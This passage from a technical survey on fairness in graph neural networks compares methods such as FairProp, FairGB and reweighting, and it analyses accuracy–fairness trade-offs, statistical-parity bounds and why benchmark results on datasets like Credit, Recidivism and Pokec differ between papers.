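Both views are right, in different situations. When the group means differ, more spread within the groups lowers ΔSP. In the earlier example with means of +0.1 and −0.1, ΔSP is 8 points if both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and 68 points if it is 0.1. FairProp's bound falls as the spread shrinks, even though ΔSP rises, because the bound is for average probabilities. If the values are log-odds, the gap in average probability is 4 to 5 points in both cases, while the yes-or-no predictions change from mixed to nearly uniform within each group.

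Once the group means are equal, spread can no longer hide a difference in means, but it can still create a gap in predictions. Suppose everyone in group A has log-odds of −2, while half of group B has −6 and the other half has +2. Both means are −2, but the average probability is 12% in group A and 44% in group B. Half of group B and nobody in group A gets a positive prediction, so ΔSP is 50 points. If group B's values were −3 and −1 instead, the gap in average probability would be about 4 points and ΔSP would be zero.

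In this example the gap comes from a *difference* in spread. If both groups had been split between −6 and +2, there would have been no gap. The bound can't distinguish these cases because it only uses the larger of the two spreads. It is also loose, allowing a gap of 100 points when the means are equal, the two class scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and $W$ does no further scaling.

For regression, where the prediction is a linear function of the representation, the spread term disappears, so equal mean representations guarantee equal mean predictions. Kariotakis and Konar also derive a bound for link prediction, which again contains both the gap and the spread.

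FairProp's objective has an optional covariance term, $\lambda\sum_k \mathrm{tr}(C_k)$, to control the spread within each group. At each step, this term moves every node towards its group's mean by a fraction $2\lambda/n_k$ of the distance, where $n_k$ is the group's size. The fraction is largest in the smallest group, whose size is $n_{\min}$, and the convergence guarantee requires it to stay below $\gamma$ there, which means $\lambda < \gamma\,n_{\min}/2$.

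Dividing by group size could make the term shrink deviations faster in the smaller group. With a nine-to-one split and $\gamma=0.1$, the reduction could be up to 10% per step in the smaller group but only about 1% in the larger. This could create a difference in spread that leaves a gap between the groups even after their means match.

In link prediction tests, the covariance term brought the gap to zero only at strengths that destroyed the model's ability to rank links. Kariotakis and Konar explain that when the means are equal, removing the spread pushes all representations towards a single point. Their main results use the projection alone.

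### FairProp's results

The table gives accuracy and ΔSP for node classification, averaged over 20 runs. The sensitive attribute on Pokec is gender.

| Graph | APPNP | FairProp | FairGAT | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 / 3.5 | 80.8 / 0.4 | 79.4 / 1.2 | 81.2 / 3.5 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 / 18.4 | 66.8 / 3.5 | 67.8 / 15.1 | 69.8 / 19.1 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 / 5.2 | 67.2 / 0.7 | 69.4 / 2.0 | 65.8 / 3.9 |
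| Pokec-n | 67.7 / 6.6 | 67.3 / 0.2 | 68.6 / 2.3 | 65.3 / 1.7 |

FairProp reduced ΔSP on all four graphs and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 6.6 points to 0.2 and accuracy from 67.7% to 67.3%. No other method compared had a smaller ΔSP on any of the graphs, although FairSAD, which separates sensitive information into its own part of the representation, tied with FairProp on Credit. FairGAT was one to two points more accurate than FairProp on the Pokec graphs, but its ΔSP on Pokec-n was about two points larger.

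The Pokec results show how equalising means differs in practice from balancing neighbourhoods. Pokec's neighbourhoods are already close to balanced by gender, so balancing them further would have changed little. APPNP still had a gap of five to seven points, and equalising the means removed most of it.

On Recidivism, here a graph of only 6,172 defendants, a gap of 3.5 points remained. The groups' means were equal, so the remaining gap must come from other differences between their distributions, or from differences between the test nodes and the whole graph. The method isn't designed to reduce ΔEO, and the experiments don't measure it.

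For link prediction, the gap fell from 0.031 to 0.003 on Cora, from 0.014 to 0.002 on Citeseer and from 0.081 to 0.003 on Pubmed. AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by 0.010 to 0.015. Several other methods had smaller gaps but lower AUC. The sensitive attribute was whether the number assigned to a paper's topic was odd or even, so these experiments test the mathematics rather than the effect on a real disparity.

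In the regression tests, the network predicted how complete a Pokec user's profile was, or a person's credit score on German Credit.

| Graph | Average error, APPNP | Average error, FairProp | Gap in means, APPNP | Gap in means, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.000 |
| Pokec-n | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.000 |
| German Credit | 0.404 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.000 |

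The gaps are zero because Kariotakis and Konar define the gap using averages over all nodes in the graph, and the last projection makes those averages equal. This barely raised the error on the Pokec graphs but raised it by 19% on German Credit. A looser tolerance lowered the German Credit error to 0.448.

Much of that increase seems avoidable. Shifting the two groups' predictions from the trained APPNP to a common mean would also bring the gap to zero. With a gap of 0.089 and about 69% of people in one group, the average shift would be 0.038. The average error can't rise by more than that, so it would be at most about 0.44. On this small graph of 1,000 people, this single correction after training would have been more accurate than FairProp.

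## Balancing groups in the training loss

The methods described so far mostly change what a node receives from its neighbours. In *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point to a different cause of unfairness, imbalance among the labelled nodes. Each training step sums one gradient per labelled node, so if most of these nodes come from one group, or from one combination of group and label, the parameters mostly fit those nodes. This could happen even if neighbourhoods were perfectly balanced or the graph had no edges.

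### Resampling and reweighting

Li and colleagues balance subgroups, meaning sets of nodes that share both a sensitive group and a label. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) gives the subgroup counts for the Credit dataset. The table shows what three kinds of rebalancing would do if the training nodes had these proportions.

| Age group | Label | People | Share of total | Weight per person, reweighting | Copies per person, oversampling | Share kept, undersampling |
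|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Negative | 5,906 | 19.7% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 12.4% |
| Larger | Positive | 21,409 | 71.4% | 1.4 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Smaller | Negative | 730 | 2.4% | 41.1 | 29.3 | 100% |
| Smaller | Positive | 1,955 | 6.5% | 15.3 | 11.0 | 37.3% |

Reweighting divides each person's loss $\ell_i$ by the size of their subgroup, $n(y_i,s_i)$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{N}{n(y_i,s_i)}\,\ell_i .$$

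All three methods give each subgroup a quarter of the total weight. In the original data, 78% of the larger group and 73% of the smaller one have the positive label, so age group helps slightly in predicting the label. After rebalancing, the share is 50% in both groups and age group alone no longer helps. Rebalancing affects only the training data, so on the actual population a classifier that made no errors would still have a ΔSP of 5.6 points.

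Li and colleagues see drawbacks in each method. Undersampling would discard 90% of the people in this example. Oversampling and reweighting keep everyone but rely heavily on a few of them. With 4,000 labelled nodes in these proportions, about 97 people in the smallest subgroup would supply a quarter of the training signal. The network could overfit to them. Large weights can also make the network assign a small subgroup's label to members of larger ones. Oversampling a graph also requires a way to connect the copies, and Li and colleagues duplicate the original node's edges.

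### Simple rebalancing against dedicated methods

Despite these drawbacks, plain rebalancing did well against four dedicated fairness methods. One, CAF, uses real people from the training data as counterfactuals. The table gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO over ten runs with GraphSAGE as the backbone. FairGB is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Method | German | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 71.8 / 28.2 / 19.4 | 88.6 / 3.8 / 2.6 | 75.8 / 15.9 / 13.5 |
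| FairGNN | 70.6 / 7.7 / 4.2 | 87.7 / 1.9 / 1.7 | 75.3 / 6.2 / 5.1 |
| EDITS | 71.7 / 8.4 / 5.7 | 84.4 / 3.7 / 4.5 | 74.1 / 11.3 / 9.4 |
| NIFTY | 69.6 / 7.7 / 5.2 | 84.1 / 5.7 / 4.1 | 74.4 / 10.7 / 8.1 |
| CAF | 70.6 / 6.6 / 1.6 | 88.0 / 2.3 / 1.2 | 75.4 / 8.6 / 6.9 |
| Reweighting | 70.4 / 4.8 / 2.2 | 87.2 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 75.2 / 4.6 / 2.8 |
| Oversampling | 70.0 / 4.0 / 2.7 | 89.4 / 1.7 / 1.5 | 79.1 / 3.9 / 2.2 |
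| FairGB | 70.8 / 2.2 / 1.2 | 92.6 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 79.4 / 1.6 / 0.9 |

Reweighting and oversampling both had a smaller average ΔSP than all four dedicated methods on all three graphs, although the standard deviations on German were as large as 8 points. Oversampling was also more accurate than plain GraphSAGE on Recidivism and Credit. But all three graphs are similarity graphs, and EDITS is the only baseline that repairs the graph. The results therefore challenge adversarial and counterfactual training more than they challenge balanced aggregation.

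As with GMMD, a small gap on Credit can come from labelling nearly everyone positive. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that FairSIN had a ΔSP of 0.5 points but labelled 99.8% of truly negative people positive, compared with 46% for a plain GCN. Li and colleagues don't report this false positive rate, but it can be calculated from their accuracy and F1 if the test nodes have the same share of positives as the whole graph. It is about 43% for GraphSAGE, 42% for reweighting, 55% for oversampling and 66% for FairGB. Reweighting therefore reduced ΔSP by 11 points without labelling more people positive, but some of FairGB's further reduction may come from labelling more people positive.

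### Mixing pairs of people

FairGB creates new training examples instead of repeating existing ones. After a period of ordinary training, it chooses a random partner $j$ for each training node $i$. The partner has either the same label and a different group, or the same group and a different label. A setting $\eta$, usually 0.5, is the probability of choosing a same-group partner. FairGB then mixes the pair's features and labels, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1:

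$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

FairGB also samples neighbours for the new node from the neighbourhoods of $i$ and $j$, with probabilities mixed by the same $\lambda$. It draws only a typical number, because linking the node to everyone connected to $i$ or $j$ would make it unusually well connected. This sampling changes aggregation as well as the loss. If 95% of $i$'s neighbours are from group A and 95% of $j$'s are from group B, an equal mix has half from each group. FairGB therefore trains partly on balanced neighbourhoods, but real people keep their original neighbours when the network makes predictions about them.

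According to a theorem in the paper, label and group become independent if positives are equally common in both groups, or if each label has the same mix of groups. Both conditions restate independence, so the theorem adds little. The important question is whether the pairing produces them. The next table shows the effect of pairing on Credit, assuming that the training nodes have the same proportions as the whole graph and that both members of each pair count equally.

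| Pairs | Positive share, larger group | Positive share, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 73% |
| Same label, other group | 78% | 78% |
| Same group, other label | 50% | 50% |
| Half of each | 60% | 74% |

Each kind of pair produces independence when used alone, but using both reverses the difference and makes it larger than before. Using both preserves independence only if the two labels or the two groups are equally common in the training set.

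The mixing itself may contribute less than the choice of pairs. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) trained networks for images, text and hospital records on selected pairs without mixing them, and often got the same improvement as with mixing. On a dataset of bird images, the best pairing rule did no better than plain resampling, but on yearbook portraits, mixing portraits of the same class helped. Li and colleagues don't test unmixed pairs. *FG-SMOTE* (2025) warns that synthesising nodes for a small class can increase disparities between subgroups.

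### Weighting subgroups by their gradients

FairGB's second component, the contribution alignment loss, weights subgroups by their gradients rather than their sizes. For each member of a pair, it computes

$$r_i = \|\nabla_f\,\ell(f(v_{\text{mix}}),\,y_i)\|_1 ,$$

where $f(v_{\text{mix}})$ is the network's output for the mixed node. If that output is the scores before the softmax, $r_i$ equals $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label $y_i$. FairGB adds these values up within each subgroup to get $R_{y,s}$, and gives the subgroup the weight

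$$w_{y,s} = \frac{\sum_{y',s'} R_{y',s'}}{R_{y,s}} .$$

Suppose one subgroup has 1,000 nodes with $p=0.9$ and another has 100 nodes with $p=0.5$. Their contributions are 200 and 100, so each node in the smaller subgroup gets twice the weight of one in the larger. Weighting by inverse size would give it ten times the weight.

This rule can work against people for whom the network performs badly. If two subgroups are the same size but $p$ is 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second, the second has four times the total gradient and so gets a quarter of the first's weight. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, giving extra weight to misclassified nodes with large gradients.

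The next table combines Li and colleagues' ablation with their results for reweighting by size. It gives accuracy and ΔSP.

| Version | German | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 71.8 / 28.2 | 88.6 / 3.8 | 75.8 / 15.9 |
| Weights from subgroup size | 70.4 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 0.7 | 75.2 / 4.6 |
| Weights from gradients | 70.4 / 4.1 | 87.2 / 1.3 | 78.2 / 5.8 |
| Mixup only | 71.8 / 7.1 | 94.0 / 1.4 | 74.5 / 6.8 |
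| Mixup and gradient weights | 70.8 / 2.2 | 92.6 / 0.8 | 79.4 / 3.3 |

Using both components gave a smaller ΔSP than either alone on all three graphs. But gradient weights alone had a smaller ΔSP than size weights only on German, so there is little evidence that gradients are the better basis. Mixup raised accuracy by five points on Recidivism, where only 100 nodes had training labels, and lowered it slightly on Credit, which had 4,000. (The paper's main experiment gives FairGB a ΔSP of 1.6 on Credit instead of 3.3, with identical accuracy.)

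### Removing the effect of neighbours or compensating for it

Bayes' rule shows what loss weights can change. For a person in group $s$ with representation $h$,

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid h,s)}{P(y=0\mid h,s)} = \log\frac{p(h\mid y=1,s)}{p(h\mid y=0,s)} + \log\frac{P(y=1\mid s)}{P(y=0\mid s)} .$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the representation, and the second depends on how common the positive label is in the group. Rebalancing the subgroups sets the second term to zero. If the aggregation weights are fixed, rebalancing does not change the averages over neighbours.

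For example, suppose that after averaging, a feature has a mean of +0.2 for people with positive labels and −0.2 for those with negative labels, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in each class. Segregated neighbourhoods add 0.09 to the value for everyone in group A and subtract 0.09 for everyone in group B. Even on perfectly rebalanced data, a classifier with a threshold of zero would predict positive for 61% of group A and 39% of group B.

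If a second feature reveals group membership, the classifier can subtract the shift, which closes the gap. Loss rebalancing can therefore compensate for homophily, but in this example only if the representation identifies the group. Balanced neighbourhoods instead work by making the group harder to identify.

Li and colleagues' visualisation fits this explanation. In a two-dimensional map of the Recidivism representations, the racial groups were mixed with plain GraphSAGE but distinguishable with FairGB. In the FairGB map, the boundary between labels ran at right angles to the boundary between groups. This is weak evidence, because such maps distort angles and distances. Recidivism's edges are also almost independent of race, so the map can't show how well rebalancing works when neighbourhoods are segregated.

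Reweighting the loss also can't recover information that averaging has destroyed. In the earlier example, everyone in group B had an average of 0.5 whatever their label, so no choice of weights could make it possible to distinguish members with different labels.

Experiments in *Grad2Fair* suggest that the two diagnoses overlap. On seven simulated graphs with increasingly uneven subgroups, the difference between the groups' average gradients among misclassified nodes had a correlation of 0.90 with the unevenness and 0.93 with ΔSP. On another seven graphs, where the features were unbiased and only the density of edges within communities varied, a related measure of gradient differences had a correlation of 0.89 with that density. Segregated edges can thus produce unequal gradients, so finding unequal gradients doesn't rule out the neighbourhoods as the cause.

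Loss weights alone may still reduce the gap on a segregated graph. On Pokec-n, *Grad2Fair*'s weighting lowered a GCN's ΔSP from 2.8 to 0.9 points, while accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%.

### Direct comparisons

Sasaki used the same graphs to compare rebalancing with methods that change aggregation. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP with a GCN backbone, using the small versions of Pokec.

| Method | Credit | Recidivism | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
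|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.2 / 3.8 | 91.3 / 8.3 | 66.5 / 7.9 | 68.6 / 7.1 |
| Undersampling | 78.1 / 2.2 | 85.2 / 9.9 | 66.6 / 3.7 | 65.0 / 1.8 |
| FairGB | 78.2 / 3.9 | 87.7 / 10.3 | 61.7 / 10.0 | 57.0 / 5.3 |
| FairDrop | 78.0 / 1.4 | 90.4 / 7.6 | 63.9 / 7.8 | 68.8 / 10.6 |
| FairSIN | 78.6 / 4.9 | 91.2 / 9.4 | 67.1 / 8.0 | 68.9 / 6.5 |

FairGB reduced ΔSP only on Pokec-z, where it lost nearly 12 points of accuracy, and it ran out of memory on five larger graphs. These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because Sasaki trained on 60% of the nodes and stopped each run at its best accuracy, and because the plain GCN's gap on Credit was already only 3.8 points.

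Undersampling had the smallest gap on both Pokec graphs, while FairDrop had the smallest on Credit and Recidivism. FairDrop increased ΔSP on Pokec-z, both here and on the full-size graph, where it raised ΔSP from 6.3 to 9.8 points and undersampling lowered it to 4.4. This suggests that segregated neighbourhoods are not the main cause of the gaps, since FairDrop should then have helped most on Pokec.

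Rebalancing can also widen the gap between groups by improving a classifier that was no better than a constant guess. In Sasaki's Wikidata graph, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians. A plain GCN had a ΔSP of 2.0 points but an accuracy of 67.1%, about what it would get by labelling everyone a politician. Undersampling raised accuracy to 72.2% and ΔSP to 19.5 points.

Rebalancing also did well without a graph. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, averaged results over several standard datasets. Reweighting with a model that ignores edges reached 70.3% accuracy and a ΔSP of 5.2 points, compared with 68.3% and 9.1 for FairDrop and 66.5% and 8.5 for FairSIN. Undersampling had the smallest ΔSP, at 3.7 points, with 66.8% accuracy. The standard deviations were often larger than these differences, but any method that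 balances aggregation should still be compared with reweighting without edges.

None of these comparisons separates the two causes. Researchers could separate them by training the same network with ordinary aggregation and loss, with balanced neighbourhoods only, with a reweighted loss only, and with both. If balancing neighbourhoods still reduced the gap after reweighting, the imbalance between subgroups couldn't fully explain the gap.

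## What group fairness costs in accuracy, and how far the comparisons can be trusted

A fairness method can lose accuracy for three reasons. The groups may differ in how often they have the positive label, the method may give less weight to neighbours that help predict the label, or the researcher may choose poor settings. Only the first causes a loss that no method can avoid, and on most of the standard graphs that loss is small. The published figures depend heavily on how each team prepared its data and chose its models. For example, a plain GCN on the Credit graph has a ΔSP of 3.5 points in one paper and 17.9 in another.

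### The cost of unequal label rates

Suppose that shares $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ of the two groups are truly positive, and that a classifier predicts positive for shares $r_A$ and $r_B$. Predicted and true shares can differ only through errors, so the groups' error rates satisfy $e_A \ge |r_A-\pi_A|$ and $e_B \ge |r_B-\pi_B|$. Exact statistical parity means that $r_A=r_B=r$, and therefore

$$e_A+e_B \;\ge\; |\pi_A-r|+|r-\pi_B| \;\ge\; |\pi_A-\pi_B| .$$

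Zhao and Gordon published this bound in 2019. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other are truly positive, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points under exact statistical parity. If the classifier leaves a statistical parity gap of ΔSP, the minimum falls by ΔSP. Equal opportunity has no such minimum, since a classifier that makes no errors satisfies it.

The minimum loss in overall accuracy is smaller, because a classifier can make all the necessary errors in the smaller group. It equals the difference in label rates multiplied by that group's share of the population. The table shows this minimum for the counts published by Sasaki, who also built three graphs from the public databases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. Edges in these graphs are relationships such as parent or sibling, the label is a type of occupation, and the sensitive attribute is nationality or,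 in Wikidata, gender. The Pokec rows cover only users whose label and region are both known.

| Graph | Truly positive in each group | Difference | Smaller group's share | Minimum loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.4% / 72.8% | 5.6 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Recidivism | 41.4% / 33.9% | 7.5 | 49% | 3.7 |
| Pokec-n | 28.9% / 27.3% | 1.5 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Pokec-z | 26.8% / 33.4% | 6.6 | 36% | 2.3 |
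| YAGO | 46.5% / 48.6% | 2.1 | 21% | 0.4 |
| DBpedia | 54.6% / 67.1% | 12.5 | 48% | 6.0 |
| Wikidata | 21.3% / 77.0% | 55.7 | 18% | 10.2 |

These losses are measured from 100% accuracy, which no network here approaches. A network that is wrong about 30% of the time in both Pokec groups has error rates that add up to 60 points, far above the bound's minimum of 6.6. The bound therefore can't explain why a method loses accuracy on Pokec. The bound matters more on Wikidata, because no classifier with exact parity can exceed 89.8% accuracy there.

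### What the edges contribute

Comparing a GCN with a neural network that ignores the graph's edges gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a balancing method should lose by discounting neighbours, because a method that ignored every neighbour would be such a network. Qian and colleagues made this comparison on the six standard graphs, using the same model selection rule and a detailed search of settings for every method. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP.

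| Graph | No edges | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Recidivism | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

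The edges added between 2.7 and 4.7 points of accuracy on the three graphs of real social ties, but on the three similarity graphs they added almost nothing or lowered accuracy. Deleting every edge from Recidivism would raise accuracy by 3.6 points and reduce ΔSP from 7.4 to 0.8, a better result than either fairness method achieved. A method that improves on GCN on Recidivism may therefore only be undoing damage from the edges.

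Qian and colleagues suggest that the similarity edges add noise. They also conclude that the edgeless network is clearly fairer on these graphs by both measures, but on Recidivism its ΔEO was 4.4 points and GCN's was 4.3. They built new synthetic, semi-synthetic and real datasets in which the edges are meant to help prediction but also amplify bias, so that a method has to deal with both.

FairGNN's small fairness gap on German evidently came from labelling nearly everyone positive, as GMMD's did on Credit. About 30% of the people in German are negative, but FairGNN's accuracy and F1 score imply that those it correctly labelled negative made up less than 1% of the dataset.

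Comparison with the edgeless network also helps to identify accuracy losses that have little to do with missing neighbours. On Pokec-n, FairGNN and NIFTY were nearly two points less accurate than the edgeless network, and their ΔSP was less than one point lower. BeMap's accuracy on Recidivism was about 78%, while features alone reached 88% in Qian and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different samples of defendants, but a plain GCN scored about the same on both. BeMap must therefore also have lost some of the information in people's own features, perhaps because it averages them with a small, noisy sample of neighbours.

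Researchers disagree about whether using Pokec's edges improves accuracy. Cong and colleagues found that, with region as the sensitive attribute, a network that used the edges was one to three points more accurate than one that ignored them. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, APPNP, which uses the edges, was three to four points less accurate than a network that ignored them on both Pokec graphs.

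### Tuning and model selection

Fairness methods have more settings than ordinary networks, so researchers have more chances to choose badly or to pick a lucky result. SF-GNN has four main settings with three or four options each, which makes 108 combinations. Lu and colleagues' main results on German, Credit, Income and Pokec-n match those of the most accurate setting in their sensitivity analysis. If they measured that accuracy on the test nodes, the accuracy they report is slightly too high.

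Researchers rarely tune competing methods as carefully as their own. Lin and colleagues ran BeMap's competitors with the default settings in each method's released code. On Recidivism, FairGNN reached 69.5% accuracy in their tests, compared with 84.5% in Qian and colleagues' paper. FMP reached 56.8%, compared with 83.7% in Zhu and colleagues' paper. Different data can't easily explain these gaps, because a plain GCN scored between 84% and 86% in all three papers. Poor settings apparently lowered the two methods' accuracy by 15 to 27 points, much more than the difference in label rates or the loss of neighbours should.

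Researchers must also choose which epoch to take the final model from. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY with a GCN backbone on the German dataset and applied three rules from earlier work for making this choice.

| Rule for choosing the epoch | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest epoch above preset accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2 | 81.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 80.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
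| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 68.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but ΔSP is three times as large in the second. The first model achieved its smaller ΔSP partly by labelling more people positive. Accuracy and F1 imply that the people it correctly labelled negative were 2% of the total, compared with 6% for the second model.

In the NIFTY paper, Agarwal and colleagues chose NIFTY's epoch by validation loss and FairGNN's by validation AUC, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the selection rule. Qian and colleagues propose one rule for every method. Among the epochs that reach 95% of the best validation accuracy, AUC and F1, it selects the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO, then repeats the search with thresholds down to 90%. As printed, the algorithm doesn't stop once it finds a suitable epoch, so it always ends with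 the fairest epoch that reaches 90% of the best scores. If the best validation accuracy is 70%, it can select a model with 63% accuracy.

### Reading a trade-off curve

Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness. Each value of the setting gives an accuracy and a ΔSP, and plotting these pairs gives a trade-off curve. One method is better than another over a range of ΔSP if it is more accurate at every ΔSP in that range.

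Even an ordinary classifier has such a curve, because a researcher can set a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels. In both groups, scores average +1 for people with positive labels and −1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | +0.20 | 84.6% | 23.3 |
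| +0.04 | −0.04 | 83.9% | 11.7 |
| +0.27 | −0.27 | 81.9% | 0 |

The first row is the most accurate choice. Halving the gap lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and closing the other half lowers it by another 2.0. The first half lowers accuracy less because moving a cut-off slightly changes predictions only for people whose labels were almost equally likely to be positive or negative. Accuracy falls here even though the first row already satisfies the bound on error rates, which add up to 31 points when the bound requires only 20.

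All three rows describe the same model. A paper that reported the first row as its baseline and the second as its fairness method would appear to have halved the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. A real improvement has to be more accurate than 83.9% at a gap of 11.7 points. Comparing methods at the same gap or the same accuracy is therefore more informative than comparing one chosen point from each.

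Kariotakis and Konar present a nearly full trade-off curve for FairProp by varying the gap it tolerates between group means. On their classification graphs, accuracy and ΔSP stayed about the same until the tolerance reached roughly 0.01. Beyond that, ΔSP rose noticeably while accuracy barely changed.

Some researchers reduce the two measures to one number. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the distance to a perfect result,

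$$\text{DTI} = \sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2+\Delta SP^2} .$$

This formula implicitly sets how much accuracy a model can lose in exchange for a fairer result, and it gives fairness less weight when accuracy is low. For a model with 70% accuracy, closing a 10-point fairness gap improves the score only if accuracy falls by less than 1.6 points. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 4.1 points.

### The same network in different papers

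The next table compares accuracy and ΔSP for a plain GCN in four papers.

| Graph | Lin and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | – | 71.5 / 36.7 | 65.1 / 6.5 | – |
| Credit | 75.8 / 17.9 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 66.0 / 3.5 | 78.2 / 3.8 |
| Recidivism | 85.9 / 8.5 | 84.5 / 7.4 | – | 91.3 / 8.3 |
| Pokec-z | 70.6 / 8.9 | 69.4 / 4.8 | – | 68.6 / 7.1 |
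| Pokec-n | 68.4 / 6.8 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 84.9 / 1.6 | 66.5 / 7.9 |
| NBA | 72.2 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 62.5 / 9.5 | – |

ΔSP is fairly consistent on Recidivism, at 7 to 9 points, but on German and Credit the largest value is more than five times the smallest. FMP's results vary even more. Its ΔSP on NBA was 18.9 points in Jiang and colleagues' own paper, 31.4 in Lin and colleagues' and 7.7 in Lu and colleagues'. On Pokec-n, the same three papers report 0.7, 32.8 and 2.8.

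The 85% accuracy on Pokec-n is unusually high, as is SF-GNN's 91%, since most papers report 65% to 70%. The most likely cause is how the label is defined. Lu and colleagues label classes 0 and 1 positive and everything else negative. By Sasaki's counts, only 6,299 of the 66,569 users in Pokec-n have both a known label and a known region. If "everything else" included missing labels, roughly 90% of users would be negative, and a classifier could reach that accuracy by always predicting negative. With few positive predictions, a small ΔSP would also be easy to achieve.

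SF-GNN's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points over ten runs, which supports this explanation. If each run tested on a new random quarter of the 6,299 users with complete records, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With a quarter of all 66,569 users, it would be about 0.2.

The Credit graph itself differs between papers, and Lu and colleagues' version has about a tenth of the usual edges. Sasaki almost certainly uses the same version, because its count of 304,754 edges is exactly twice Lu and colleagues' 137,377 plus one edge from each of the 30,000 people to themselves. The two papers' GCNs also have nearly the same ΔSP. Kariotakis and Konar use another version with exactly five edges per person, on which APPNP's ΔSP was 3.5 points. The number of edges can't explain all the differences in ΔSP, however, because Lin and colleagues' version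 is also sparse and has the largest gap.

Lu and colleagues' loss function weights the two labels equally in training, which makes the network predict the rarer label more often. On Credit, labelling everyone positive would be right 77.9% of the time with a ΔSP of zero, while none of the eleven methods in their comparison exceeds 73% accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to rank these methods, because guessing the more common label raises it and the class weights discourage that guess.

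Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. The Recidivism graph in Kariotakis and Konar's experiments has 6,172 defendants and seven features, while the usual one has 18,876 defendants and 18 features. The number of defendants matches a widely used version of the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, so this is probably a different dataset. That would explain why APPNP's accuracy was 67% there, when a GCN usually reaches about 85% or more on Recidivism. The number of features in Pokec-z also varies, with 59 in Lin and colleagues' version, 69 in Qian and colleagues' and 277 in Sasaki's.

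The amount of training data also differs. For Recidivism, it ranges from 100 labelled people in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments to over 11,000 in Sasaki's.

### Gaps that chance can produce

ΔSP is an absolute value, so random differences between the groups never cancel out. Even if a classifier gives everyone the same probability of a positive prediction, one group in a finite test set will receive positive predictions at a somewhat higher rate than the other. The table gives the average ΔSP that results when a quarter of the people are in the test set and positive predictions are as common as positive labels.

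| Graph | People in the test set | From the smaller group | Average ΔSP from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 101 | 27 | 9.0 |
| German | 250 | 78 | 5.0 |
| Pokec-n, small version | 1,546 | 536 | 2.1 |
| Credit | 7,500 | 671 | 1.3 |
| Recidivism | 4,719 | 2,329 | 1.1 |

On the NBA dataset, ten of the eleven methods that Lu and colleagues tested had a ΔSP between 7.7 and 13.4 points, which is close to what chance would produce. The eleventh, SF-GNN, averaged 2.3 points over ten random test sets, which is surprisingly low for test sets of this size. Ten other settings of SF-GNN gave 4.8 to 9.3 points, so the 2.3 may be due to luck.

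Repeating a run with new random seeds doesn't remove this problem if the test set stays the same. The standard deviation then reflects only differences in training, because every run is tested on the same unusual selection of people. A very small ΔSP with a very small standard deviation may therefore be specific to that test set. New random splits give a more accurate measure of the uncertainty.

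The number of runs also limits how small a difference can be detected. If ΔSP has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, two methods with five runs each need to differ by about 2.9 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 runs each, as in Kariotakis and Konar's experiments, 1.3 points is enough. Many improvements in this literature are one or two points over five runs. Lu and colleagues give standard deviations only for their own method, so readers can't make this check for the other methods.

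### Independent benchmarks

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) argues that existing results are hard to compare because papers use different fairness measures, experimental settings and tasks, and it proposes a common protocol.

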